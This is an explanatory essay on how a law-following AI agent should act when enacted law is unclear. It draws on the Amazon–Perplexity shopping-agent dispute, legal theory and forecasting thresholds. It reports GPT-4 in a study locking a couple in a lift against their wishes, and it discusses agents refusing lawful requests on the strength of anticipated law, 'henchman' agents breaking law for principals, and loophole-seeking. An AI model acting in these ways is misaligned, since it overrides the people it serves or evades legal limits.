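# Whether a law-following AI should comply with pending, anticipated or soft law

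## What a law-following AI is and where the law gives it no answer

A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means while otherwise serving its principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can take actions such as logging into accounts, spending money and filing forms. The design assumes that the agent can tell which actions are illegal. It usually can, because the law is clear on matters such as fraud, but it has difficulty when enacted law gives no clear answer. Enacted law here means constitutions, statutes, binding regulations and binding precedent, adopted by a body with authority to make them.

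Suppose that in April 2026 a woman in California asks her AI agent to log into her Amazon account and buy a kettle. Amazon has told the agent's developer to keep its software off the site. The relevant statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, which *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (Jones Day, 2026) summarises as a ban on obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization. The customer has authorized the agent, but Amazon has not. In the closest precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have shared their passwords. That ruling favours Amazon, but the case did not involve an AI agent.

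In the real dispute behind this example, two courts reached opposite answers within five months, though Congress had not changed the statute. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent. On 9 March 2026, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a district judge found that Amazon would probably win and granted an injunction against Comet. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the appeals court's reasoning that "the user", not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

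In April, the agent could have decided what to do about the kettle by reading the statute for itself, guessing how the appeals court would rule, or looking for a regulator's guidance on shopping agents or a bill that would settle the point. These are different rules for acting when the law in force gives no clear answer, and they can lead to different answers to the same request. The question is which of them a law-following AI should use, and whether it should give any weight to norms that do not yet bind anyone, or never will.

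### Loyalty within the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for law-following AI agents. It starts from the ordinary law of agency, under which a human agent owes her principal obedience only to lawful instructions and is liable for her own wrongs even if she was following orders. It proposes that developers build AI agents on the same pattern.

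They contrast law-following AIs with what they call "AI henchmen". A henchman is also loyal, and it often obeys the law, but only because getting caught would hurt its principal. They compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit, and to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only as a forecast of what will happen to him. A henchman breaks the law when doing so benefits its principal. They expect strong demand for henchmen, because every legal constraint on an agent makes its principal's goals harder to achieve. A henchman would also have some advantages over a human accomplice, since it would have no selfish reason to trade testimony for a plea bargain and its memory might be erasable.

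An AI agent can break the law in its own right only if the law imposes duties on it. *Law-Following AI* proposes imposing such duties without making the agent a legal person. Legal persons have both rights and duties, but young children have rights and few duties, so an entity could in principle have duties and no rights. The article calls such an entity a "legal actor". To the objection that an AI system is a mere tool, it replies that although nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could perceive an imminent murder. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report the objection that nobody can fairly judge whether an agent broke a duty unless the agent has some procedural rights, such as counsel and appeal. They accept this, and maintain only that AI agents could still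 have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

The proposal focuses first on government use of AI agents. In one of its examples, a state prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the missed doses permanently damage the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI agent did the same thing, he would have no claim against it under that statute, which covers only a "person", and the state itself may be immune. The case for building lawfulness into an agent beforehand is strongest where lawsuits after the fact work this badly. O'Keefe and his co-authors are unsure when the law should require it for private uses. They care far more about the core of constitutional, criminal and tort law than about other rules. They do not want perfect obedience to every rule, and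 they would sometimes let an agent take an action that may turn out to be illegal.

The article by O'Keefe and colleagues grew out of posts that O'Keefe published in 2022, and the definition of a law-following AI has changed since then. In 2022 it meant an AI that rigorously complied with a defined set of human-made rules, interpreted them using lawyers' methods, and treated them as applying to it as they would to a human. It mattered little whether a legislature had enacted the rules, so a developer could include a voluntary code among them and the agent would follow it as law. The 2025 definition ties the idea to actual law, and part of its appeal is that democratic legislatures, rather than AI companies, choose the constraints. That makes it much less clear what the agent should do with a norm that no legislature has adopted. The article leaves the question of how to handle unclear law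 to future research.

### What counts as law, and how much

The range starts with law in force, meaning enacted law whose duties already apply, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The next category is enacted law whose duties start later. The European Union has enacted its AI Act, for example, but the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. A company that ignores those duties today breaks no law, though it knows roughly what they will require.

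Pending law is a bill, proposed regulation or signed treaty that has started but not finished the process of becoming binding. *Law-Following AI* mentions several American state bills that would make some developers liable when their models injure people through criminal or tortious behavior. Each such bill is pending law until it passes or fails. Anticipated law is law that an observer expects but nobody has formally proposed. An expected statute requiring every shopping agent to identify itself to every website would be anticipated law as long as no legislator had introduced it.

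Unlike pending law, much soft law is not on its way to becoming binding. It includes guidance, codes, standards and voluntary commitments, which create expectations but which nobody can directly enforce as law. In its Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices, for example, the European Commission interprets the ban on manipulative techniques as covering AI systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, as O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings. The proceedings also cite the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary commitment in which states declare that their use of AI in war must accord with international humanitarian law. The Declaration restates binding humanitarian law, although it is not itself binding. A non-binding document can therefore restate or interpret binding obligations, and an agent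 that discarded all such documents unread would miss this.

Court decisions are hard to place in any such ranking. The March ruling against Perplexity bound the parties but no other court. The August ruling is precedent within the Ninth Circuit, but it concerned a preliminary injunction, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes its holding as reached on the facts presented. It was also the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents and this statute, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Appeals courts in the rest of the country can still disagree, so the kettle request is now fairly safe in California but its legal status in New York remains uncertain.

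### Four kinds of gap

A legal gap is a case on which enacted law is silent, indeterminate or in conflict with itself. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, defines the law as silent when the reach of one of its rules depends on a question that the law leaves open. One example is a statute that uses a phrase as a technical term but never defines it. The anti-hacking statute comes close to this, because it makes liability depend on "authorization" without defining the word. The lack of a statute about buying kettles, however, is not a gap, because people may generally do what no law forbids.

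Vagueness is the most common kind of gap. Capps imagines an ordinance against yellow houses. Light with a wavelength of about 580 nanometres is clearly yellow and light of about 600 is clearly orange, but at 590 there seems to be no fact of the matter. The word "reasonable", which appears throughout the law, is vague in the same way. Capps adds that borderline cases are the most likely to reach court, because both sides think they might win. Judges therefore see unusually hard cases. An agent running everyday errands would presumably face easier ones, so the share of its decisions that fall into gaps may be smaller than published court decisions suggest.

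Two rules conflict when both apply and an actor cannot obey both. Legal systems have priority rules for many of these cases, such as the rule that a constitution overrides a statute. With AI agents, it may also be unclear whose law applies, since a single purchase could involve four countries. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several possibilities: the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, or where the people it affects live.

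Technology has also overtaken some rules. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Congress wrote the anti-hacking law against something like breaking and entering, and that a shopping agent is different. More generally, Kolt and colleagues write that lawmakers designed most laws with human abilities in mind and expected only partial enforcement. Rules against market manipulation, for example, assume human traders and firms, and large numbers of capable AI agents might learn to get around them. There is a true gap when it is unclear how a law's wording applies to a new technology. Strictly speaking, there is no gap when the wording gives a clear answer that lawmakers might no longer want, but looking past enacted law is most tempting in those cases.

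Legal theorists dispute whether the law has gaps at all. H. L. A. Hart held that general words have a settled core of meaning and an uncertain fringe, where judges have to use discretion. Ronald Dworkin answered that law includes moral principles as well as rules, and that these supply a right answer even in hard cases. Most scholars now side with Hart, but Capps tentatively argues that the law has no gaps, without relying on Dworkin's moral principles. One of his arguments is that disciplinary bodies have punished judges who decided close cases by tossing a coin, which would be odd if the law gave no answer in those cases. Another relies on closure rules. In criminal cases the rule of lenity resolves doubt in the defendant's favour, and in general the party with the burden of persuasion loses a tie. If the government must prove that the house is yellow and cannot, the owner wins. Surden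 takes a less sweeping position in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, starting from the observation that legal outcomes are more determinate in some contexts than in others.

An agent cannot wait for this dispute to be settled, and it may not need to. Even on Capps's view, the right answer can be so hard to discern that a judge has to make an educated guess. Closure rules determine who wins a lawsuit, which is not quite the same as determining how an agent should behave beforehand. An agent that treated every tie as permission would feel free to take any borderline action as long as the injured party would bear the burden of proof. So whether or not the law has gaps, an agent often cannot be confident of what the law requires, and it still has to decide what to do.

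### Stricter norms, looser norms and private lawmaking

A non-binding norm can be stricter or looser than the law in force. Suppose an industry code asks shopping agents to announce themselves to every site, and no law requires it. An agent that follows the code breaks no law, though its principal may get worse service, for instance if Amazon then turns the agent away. Now suppose a bill in Congress would let customers send agents to a site over the owner's objection, in a part of the country where binding precedent lets the owner refuse them. An agent that relied on the bill would break current law, because Congress has not passed the bill. An agent that relied on a regulator's announcement that it will not enforce some rule would also break current law. The rule is still in force, and other people may be able to sue under it.

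Following a stricter norm can still break the law, however. If a pending privacy bill would forbid handing over certain records and a court has ordered their disclosure, an agent that obeys the bill defies the court. Following a non-binding norm is extra caution if the agent can also comply with the law in force, and lawbreaking if it cannot, even when the motive is public-spirited. Where the law has a genuine gap, it may be impossible to compare the two, because nobody knows how strict the law in force is.

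Extra caution may also lead the AI to make law. An AI legislates on its own authority when it holds other people to a general rule that no lawmaking body has adopted and that its principal has not chosen. An agent that refuses to buy the kettle because it reads the anti-hacking statute as forbidding the purchase is interpreting existing law, even if it does so badly. A shopkeeper who tells her agent to follow a voluntary code has chosen the rule herself. But an agent that expects Congress to outlaw shopping agents in 2028, and holds every customer to the ban now, is enforcing a rule that Congress has not enacted. One over-cautious shop assistant does little harm this way, but a model that serves millions of people could change what is in practice allowed. Kolt and colleagues raise a related fear that AI systems that help to draft and interpret statutes would in effect be writing the law they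 are subject to, without any legitimate authority to do so.

Four positions on what the agent should do deserve serious consideration. It could follow only enacted law, relying on its first-order legal judgment (its own view of what the legal materials require) and leaving to its principal whatever they do not forbid. It could predict what courts would decide and act on that prediction, even where it would have read the statute differently. It could follow regulators' guidance, codes and other soft law, on the ground that these show what responsible conduct looks like before any court has ruled or legislature has legislated. Or it could act on pending or expected legislation, so that it already behaves as the law will probably soon require.

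## The case for following only enacted law

An agent that follows only enacted law does what its principal wants unless that law forbids it. The agent may read a pending bill or a regulator's guidance to learn what the law in force means, but neither counts as a reason to refuse. The first reason for this rule is that most people and institutions have no power to change anyone else's legal duties, however sensible their proposals are.

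### Authority and advance notice

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) shows how strict American law is about how Congress legislates. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. A federal statute allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such a suspension on its own, and in 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled Chadha's and five others without debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court accepted that this one-chamber veto might be convenient but still struck it down. It held that when Congress alters people's legal rights and duties, both chambers must pass the measure and then present it to the president to sign or veto.

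A bill that has passed only the House has a weaker claim to legal force than the House's vote against Chadha, because a statute had authorized that vote. A bill introduced last week may have the support of only one senator. An agent that treats such a bill as binding gives it an effect that Congress could not give it without finishing the legislative procedure. Agency regulations do not pass through both chambers either, but an agency can adopt binding rules only if a statute gives it that power.

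*Chadha* limits Congress, though, not shopping agents. Anyone may act as if a bill had already passed, and a company might do so to avoid rebuilding a product later. For agents, the case implies only that a pending bill creates no duty, so an agent that refuses because of one cannot honestly tell its principal that the law requires the refusal.

The argument from notice comes from Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides cases one by one without general rules, keeps his rules secret, legislates retroactively, writes rules that nobody can understand, contradicts himself, demands the impossible, changes the rules too often for anyone to plan around them, and ignores the rules he has announced. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in any one of these ways had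 made no law at all, rather than bad law.

Pending law does poorly on several of Fuller's tests. A bill is public, but a committee can rewrite it next week, and a rival bill may require the opposite. Holding people to a bill today also resembles retroactive legislation, since it means judging their conduct by a standard that was not law when they acted. Anticipated law does worse because nobody has written it down, so a customer whose agent refused her request could not look up the rule behind the refusal.

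Fair notice matters most in criminal law, where an old maxim holds that there is no crime without law. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned William McBoyle's conviction for moving a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The statute covered stolen motor vehicles, and its definition ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Those words could include an aeroplane, but Holmes wrote for the Court that an ordinary reader would picture something that runs on land, and that people deserve fair warning in language they understand. Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945, so even a correct prediction of that amendment in 1931 would have come fourteen years before it became law.

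The requirement of notice protects people less outside criminal law. The American ban on retroactive statutes applies only to punishment, and in 1994 the Supreme Court let Congress apply a tax change to a transaction from about a year before. Court rulings usually apply retroactively too. For example, the Ninth Circuit's August ruling on Perplexity's browser also bears on somebody's purchase of a kettle in April. An agent that follows only enacted law can therefore leave its principal with a liability that nobody could have found in the statute book when the agent acted. This is a drawback of following only enacted law, although legislators who backdate a law are more to blame for the liability than the agent is.

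### Elected lawmakers or AI companies

At present, constraints on an agent beyond its principal's wishes come mostly from the company that built the agent. *Law-Following AI* illustrates the problem with Google's Gemini image generator. In early 2024, Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Critics concluded that the company's employees were building their own politics into the product. The article argues that in a republic the law, though morally imperfect, has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. Two chambers with different electorates have to agree on a statute, and independent courts can check it against the constitution.

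The article also gives a procedural argument, which bears more directly on legal gaps. Lawyers broadly agree on which sources are authoritative, and when they disagree about what those sources require, courts can settle the dispute. Ethics has no equivalent, so two people who disagree about whether an agent acted unfairly cannot appeal to a body whose ruling both must accept. Kolt and colleagues add that companies often choose their models' principles opaquely and with little public input, whereas democratic lawmaking is ideally transparent and accountable.

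These arguments are good against an agent that invents its own rules, and fairly good against a voluntary code that a few companies drafted for themselves. They are weaker against a regulator's guidance or a bill with majority support, because officials and legislators wrote those and are somewhat accountable to the public for them. The arguments also assume a democracy, and *Law-Following AI* itself lists repression by authoritarian governments among the dangers of agents that rigorously obey the law.

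Neither work concludes that enacted law should be an agent's only constraint. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", and *Law-Following AI* allows for moral reasoning on top of it. The case for following *only* enacted law needs the further claim that a principal should be free to do whatever the law leaves open. Developers would still have considerable influence. Kolt and colleagues list choices that somebody has to make before an agent can follow the law, including which areas of law it obeys and whether it reads statutes by their wording or by their purpose.

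### Treating silence as permission

When enacted law gives no clear answer, an agent that follows this rule could go ahead, work out its own reading of the law, or stop and ask a human. Going ahead is the purest version of the rule. It relies on the common-law principle that people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and it keeps the agent from inventing prohibitions. It also takes little effort, since an agent that finds no prohibition can continue its task.

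An English case shows both the appeal of the principle and its main weakness. In 1979 James Malone sued the police for tapping his telephone. No statute authorized the tapping, but the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, could find no law against it either. He held that the police, like anyone else in England, may do whatever the law does not forbid. He plainly disliked the result and urged Parliament to legislate. In 1984 the European Court of Human Rights found that the tapping had violated Malone's right to privacy, because English law did not make clear when officials could tap telephones. Parliament passed a statute on interception the next year.

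Treating the law's silence as permission protects liberty when private citizens do it, but it can reduce liberty when officials do it, because the state's freedom to act often restricts someone else's. American federal agencies therefore need a grant of power before they act, and they do not have one if the law is silent. This matters because the case for law-following AI is strongest in government. A police department's AI agent that treated silence as permission would repeat Malone's case at a much larger scale. This version could still work for private principals if government AI agents treated silence as prohibition and looked for legal authority before acting.

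Treating legal silence as permission also resolves fewer cases than it seems to. It works when no law addresses the subject, such as the colour of kettles. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is different because it depends on the meaning of a word in a statute. An agent that calls this silence has in effect decided that unclear prohibitions do not count. Some critics go further and say that even when the law is truly silent, permission is a policy choice that somebody has to defend.

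### Loopholes, purposes and the internal point of view

The most serious practical worry about letting AI agents follow only enacted law is that capable agents would be good at finding loopholes. *Law-Following AI* includes this among its unsolved problems. An agent that must stay lawful has a strong incentive to find lawful routes to its goal, and some of these will use gaps that lawmakers would close if they knew about them. Suppose that a city caps rent increases on leases of a year or more, and a landlord's agent moves every tenant onto a lease of 364 days. One landlord with a clever lawyer could do this today, but if the same model managed half the leases in the city, the cap could lose much of its effect before the council next met. Congress took fourteen years to close a gap in a statute about stolen vehicles by adding aeroplanes, but very few people were in a position to exploit that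 gap at the time.

Defenders of enacted law can reply that a law's meaning depends on its purpose as well as its wording. In an example Fuller gave in 1958, a statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man nods off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Under the literal wording, only the passenger is guilty, but Fuller thought the statute was obviously aimed at the man with the pillow. Interpreting a law by its purpose, which lawyers call purposive interpretation, can therefore close a loophole without new legislation.

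Courts have done this for a long time. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to get valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, had the shares moved into it under the rules for corporate reorganizations, and dissolved it six days after creating it. Every step matched the wording of the tax code. The Supreme Court held that this was not a reorganization in the sense Congress meant, because the new company never had any business to do. The 364-day lease looks similar if the landlord intends to renew it every year.

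A law's purpose can be hard to identify, however. The council may have exempted short leases deliberately to get the cap passed, and an agent that extended the cap to them would undo that compromise. The Supreme Court made this point in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987), reasoning that legislatures do not pursue a statute's purpose without limit, so what furthers the purpose is not automatically the law. Purposive interpretation seems safest in cases like Gregory's, where a transaction has no point except to fit the words. An agent that used it more freely would soon be trying to improve statutes instead of following them.

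Another reply draws on Hart's idea of the internal point of view. Someone takes this view of a rule when she treats it as a standard for her own conduct and for criticising other people's, not just as a warning about penalties. She need not think the rule morally good. A driver with this attitude stops at a red light on an empty road at night, whereas Holmes's bad man stops only if he might be caught. *Law-Following AI* suggests designing agents to behave like the first driver, whether or not a machine can have attitudes.

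The internal point of view rules out a lot of bad behaviour, such as hiding evidence or breaking a law whenever the fine is smaller than the profit, but it does not rule out using loopholes. A scrupulous accountant may fully accept the tax code as binding and still claim every deduction in it, because she sees claiming them as part of following the code. The internal point of view determines how seriously an agent takes a rule, but the agent still needs a way to decide what the rule requires.

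### When the agent reads the law for itself

In the version that relies on first-order legal judgment, the agent reads the statute, the definitions, the precedents and the context as a careful lawyer would, and acts on the reading it finds most convincing. Unlike treating silence as permission, this gives an answer in the kettle case, though the agent must then accept that answer.

Hart used the term "open texture" to explain why careful reading sometimes fails to settle what a rule covers. His standard example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove all such cases: lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they therefore have not decided what they want in each. The council that banned vehicles had never weighed a child's fun against the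 peace of the park, so someone has to make that choice for the first time when the toy car turns up.

This weakens the argument from *Chadha*. A statute has authority because both chambers agreed to it, but on Hart's account, there are some questions that neither chamber ever agreed how to answer. Judges are responsible for filling such gaps, and nobody has given a shopping agent that responsibility. The agent can still say that it is trying to apply enacted law, but in these cases the lawmaking procedure doesn't give its conclusion authority.

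*Law-Following AI* warns that, under this version, an agent's reading of the legal materials might lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that it could threaten the stability of the legal order if it readily acted on them. A model with a strange theory of the tax code might apply it to millions of tax returns within days, whereas a law professor with the same theory would publish an article. The paper adds that outsiders need some way to tell whether an agent is honestly trying to find a reasonable interpretation or merely constructing a defence of what its principal wants.

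*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an unorthodox reading. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, controlled an imaginary lift and was told to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A passenger had mentioned that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety and released them only after some time. Its reading of "through inaction" is not absurd, but few human lift operators would have acted on it.

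### How far models disagree about the same rule

He and colleagues also measured how often models disagree about what a written rule requires. They took 56 rules from a published version of the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, and rephrased each as a command. They asked five open-weight models, made by Alibaba, Meta and Google, whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One required a response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

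Those figures count even a single dissenter as disagreement, so they make the disagreement look larger than it is in a typical split. The study's main measure, the entropy of the verdicts, is finer. If a share *p* of the judges answer yes and the rest answer no, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It equals 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the judges divide evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one split scores about 0.72 and a three-to-two split about 0.97.

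The team then tried to reduce disagreement by telling all the models how to interpret the rules. They wrote twelve instructions based on methods that judges use. One called for a narrow reading, close to textualism, which sticks to the words of a statute, and another for a broad reading, close to purposivism. The other ten came from more specific canons, the rules of thumb courts use to resolve ambiguous wording. The team tested the instructions on the five rules that had produced the most disagreement, across 5,000 conversations. For all five, average disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Choosing a method and sticking to it therefore helped, but more with some rules than others. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

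Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though they read a few rules narrowly. He and colleagues found this by taking the conversations where the narrow and broad instructions produced opposite verdicts and checking which one matched the model's verdict without instructions. If models read criminal statutes the same way, an agent meant to follow only enacted law would tend to find prohibitions where a court applying the rule of lenity would not, and so would enforce somewhat more than the law.

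In a separate experiment, a model rewrote five disputed rules, and another model judged the results while playing twelve interpreters, each using a different method. Average entropy ranged from 0.265 to 0.413 with the original wording and from 0.016 to 0.096 with the best rewritten versions. For instance, a rule to "respect" everyone's privacy and property became a rule not to "infringe upon" them, and its entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096. Seven people compared the old and new wording, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions the team selected. Even so, a lawyer would see a different duty in one rewritten rule, which only forbids a model to promote or condone torture, while the original told it to discourage and oppose torture.

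Legislatures and agencies can rewrite an unclear rule like this, but an agent that follows only enacted law has to apply the wording as it stands. Of the two remedies, it can use only the interpretive instructions, which someone has to choose. Five models that share an interpretive method can still agree on a misreading.

These numbers probably overstate how much a current agent would disagree with others about a statute. The models in the study were fairly small even for 2025, and a rule such as "demonstrate caution" is vaguer than most legislation and comes with no definitions or case law. But gaps occur in the vague parts of legislation, and "reasonable" is no more precise than "caution". The study gives good reason to state the interpretive method, but less reason to think that doing so would make first-order judgment reliable in the hardest cases. One proposed remedy is to have the agent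 predict how a court would read the statute instead of relying on its own reading.

### Stopping to ask a human

In the most cautious version of this approach, the agent stops whenever enacted law is unclear, so it doesn't make law by permitting or forbidding something on its own authority. Stopping also keeps the agent from reaching radically unorthodox conclusions, or at least gives a human the chance to catch them.

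It can be hard to find the right human to ask. The woman who wants a kettle will say yes, but that doesn't settle whether Amazon's objection overrides her permission. In a prison, referring a doubtful order to the warden who gave it puts no check on the warden. A lawyer would be better to ask, but an hour of a lawyer's time costs more than a kettle, and in April a lawyer would also have had to guess what the appeals court would do. *Law-Following AI* expects agents to consult lawyers in some hard cases, but warns that doing so for every legal question would make them dramatically less efficient.

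Frequent questions also stop working as a safeguard, because people who have to approve every trivial step get used to approving everything. OpenAI acknowledges this risk in its rules for agents. Asking makes most sense when the human knows something the agent does not, such as whether the principal already has Amazon's written permission. If both are equally unsure what a statute means, asking only passes the problem to the human, who then needs a rule for resolving it too. This leaves open how much must be at stake before asking is worth the delay.

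The three versions therefore work better together. An agent acting for a private principal can treat true silence in the law as permission, but if a rule's wording might cover the case, the agent has to interpret it using a method its developer has stated publicly. This is still a policy of following only enacted law, though it is less simple than it sounds.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, comes close to this position. Its October 2025 version has a section headed "Comply with applicable laws", which tells a model to operate within "applicable legal constraints". These may depend on where the developer and the user are. If local law requires the model to omit more from an answer than OpenAI's own rules do, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Developers and users cannot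 override the section, but OpenAI can.

The section does not mention pending bills, expected legislation, regulators' guidance or voluntary codes, or explain what to do when the applicable law is unclear. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI tells models to refuse a request only when its hierarchy of instructions requires it, and not to make enforcing law or morality a goal of their own. Together, these passages suggest that a model should not refuse a request because of a bill that has not yet become law. Some lawful requests are still unacceptable because OpenAI adds many restrictions of its own, including rules on privacy and dangerous information.

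OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, which it does not want its models to pursue autonomously. That position fits the case for following only enacted law, since a model that refused its users today because it thought a future statute would be good for them would be doing roughly what OpenAI wants to avoid.

OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a December 2025 update that added principles for users under 18, and an August 2026 update that dealt with teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do. Neither summary mentions a change to the section on law. If that section is unchanged, a model is still instructed to comply with an unclear statute but has no guidance on how to interpret it.

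## The case for predicting what courts will do

An agent can also handle unclear law by predicting how a court would decide the case and acting on that prediction. A model with an eccentric theory of the tax code can usually predict that no judge would accept it, so under this rule it would not apply the theory to anyone's tax return. Human lawyers already work this way much of the time. A client who asks whether a plan is legal often wants to know what would happen if somebody sued, and a good lawyer answers that question whatever she thinks of the judges.

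### Holmes and the bad man

The classic source for this approach is *The Path of the Law* (1897), a lecture Holmes gave while a judge in Massachusetts. He said that the object of legal study is prediction. Judges can call on the power of the state, and people pay lawyers to tell them when that power might be used against them. Lawyers use statutes, treatises and past decisions as evidence for these predictions. A lawyer doesn't mention that her client wore a white hat when he made a contract, because she expects the court to act the same way whatever he wore.

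Holmes suggested looking at law as a bad man would, to keep it separate from morality. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. He wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, not whether law is a system of reason or a deduction from moral principles. Holmes himself defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it. The bad man also sees little difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount.

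Holmes said he was setting morality aside only to see the law clearly. He did not recommend being a bad man, and he said that practising law tends to make people good citizens. *Law-Following AI* cites the legal philosopher David Luban's distinction between the bad man, who breaks a contract and pays the damages, and the "very bad man", who breaks it, refuses to pay and obstructs the people trying to collect. The article places AI henchmen closer to the very bad man. A developer can therefore use Holmes's method of finding out what the law is without copying the bad man's reasons for obeying it.

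The lecture also explains why forecasting might work better than deduction when the law is unclear. Holmes thought that judges write in the language of logic but decide cases by weighing competing policies, often unconsciously. The weight they give each policy changes, and he warned that a slight shift in the public's habits of mind could reopen a large part of the law. An agent that studied how courts behave might detect some of this weighing and how it changes, all of which an agent that only deduced conclusions from statutes would miss.

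### What a court's authority adds

*Law-Following AI* calls prediction a "more intuitively appealing option" than letting an agent rely on its own judgment, though it leaves the choice to future research. Its main reason is that prediction ties the agent to human officials whose job is already to settle legal disputes. In American legal culture, conscientious people give a court's interpretation special weight even when no judgment binds them personally. But some scholars, known as departmentalists, think Congress and the president may interpret the Constitution for themselves. They would presumably object to an executive-branch agent that always deferred to judges.

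Other people can also check predictions. If two models predict different holdings from the Ninth Circuit, the court's eventual ruling shows whether either was right, whereas no later event can settle which of two readings of "authorization" is best. A developer can record an agent's forecasts and compare them with the rulings. This helps with the worry that an agent might present its principal's wishes as legal interpretation, because an agent that kept forecasting victory for its principal would build up a visible record of mistakes.

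### Turning a forecast into a decision

To use a forecast, an agent has to choose a court and a date, then estimate the probability *p* that this court would hold the act unlawful. It goes ahead if *p* ≤ *t*, where the threshold *t* is the highest probability it may accept.

The answer can depend on which court the AI tries to predict. In April 2026, it was easy to forecast what the district judge in the Perplexity case would say about the kettle, because she had just ruled for Amazon. A forecast of the Ninth Circuit would have been much less certain but more useful, since that court could overturn her. *Law-Following AI* gives another reason to look above the trial courts, which is that a single district judge, perhaps one with an odd legal philosophy, could otherwise change how every law-following agent behaves. It suggests that randomly selected panels of district judges from around the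 country should hear disputes about the law that governs these agents.

The agent should forecast the law as a court would state it in its final ruling, because rulings usually apply retroactively. If Amazon sued over the kettle, that ruling might not come for two years.

Suppose that in April the agent thought there was a 50% chance that the Ninth Circuit would treat the developer's software, and not the customer, as having accessed Amazon's computers. If the court did so, the agent expected an 80% chance that it would find the access unauthorized. If the court treated the customer as the one with access, the chance of a violation was only 2%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one an agent would need:

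*p* = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.41

With a threshold of 5%, the agent refuses. In August the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the user had accessed the site. If the agent now puts only a 2% chance on the court changing its mind, *p* falls to about 3.6%, and the agent buys the kettle. For a customer in New York, the agent might put a 20% chance on a different appeals court disagreeing. In that case *p* is about 18%, and the agent still refuses.

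The agent refused in April because of its threshold as much as its forecast. It thought the court would probably find no violation, so an agent that did whatever a court would probably allow would have bought the kettle. With a 5% threshold, an agent refuses even acts that a court would uphold nine times out of ten. The threshold is a rule of caution added to the forecast, so a developer who describes it as deference to the courts gives an incomplete description.

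A 5% limit on the chance that an act is unlawful could still allow many violations. If an agent performed 1,000 unrelated acts, each with exactly a 5% chance of being unlawful, the expected number of violations would be 50. The actual number would usually fall between about 36 and 64, and the chance of no violations, 0.95 to the power of 1,000, is effectively zero. Most acts would be safer than the limit requires, so the real total should be lower. If the probabilities were spread evenly between zero and 5%, the expected number would be 25. To guarantee an expected total of no more than one, the developer would have to set the threshold at 0.1%, but nobody can be 99.9% sure of the law in a lot of ordinary business.

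If the acts all depend on the same legal question, as 1,000 kettle purchases from Amazon would, the expected number of violations is still 50, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 1,000. A model that serves millions of customers will often be in this position. Its developer then risks a large number of violations at once, which is easy to miss when assessing each purchase separately.

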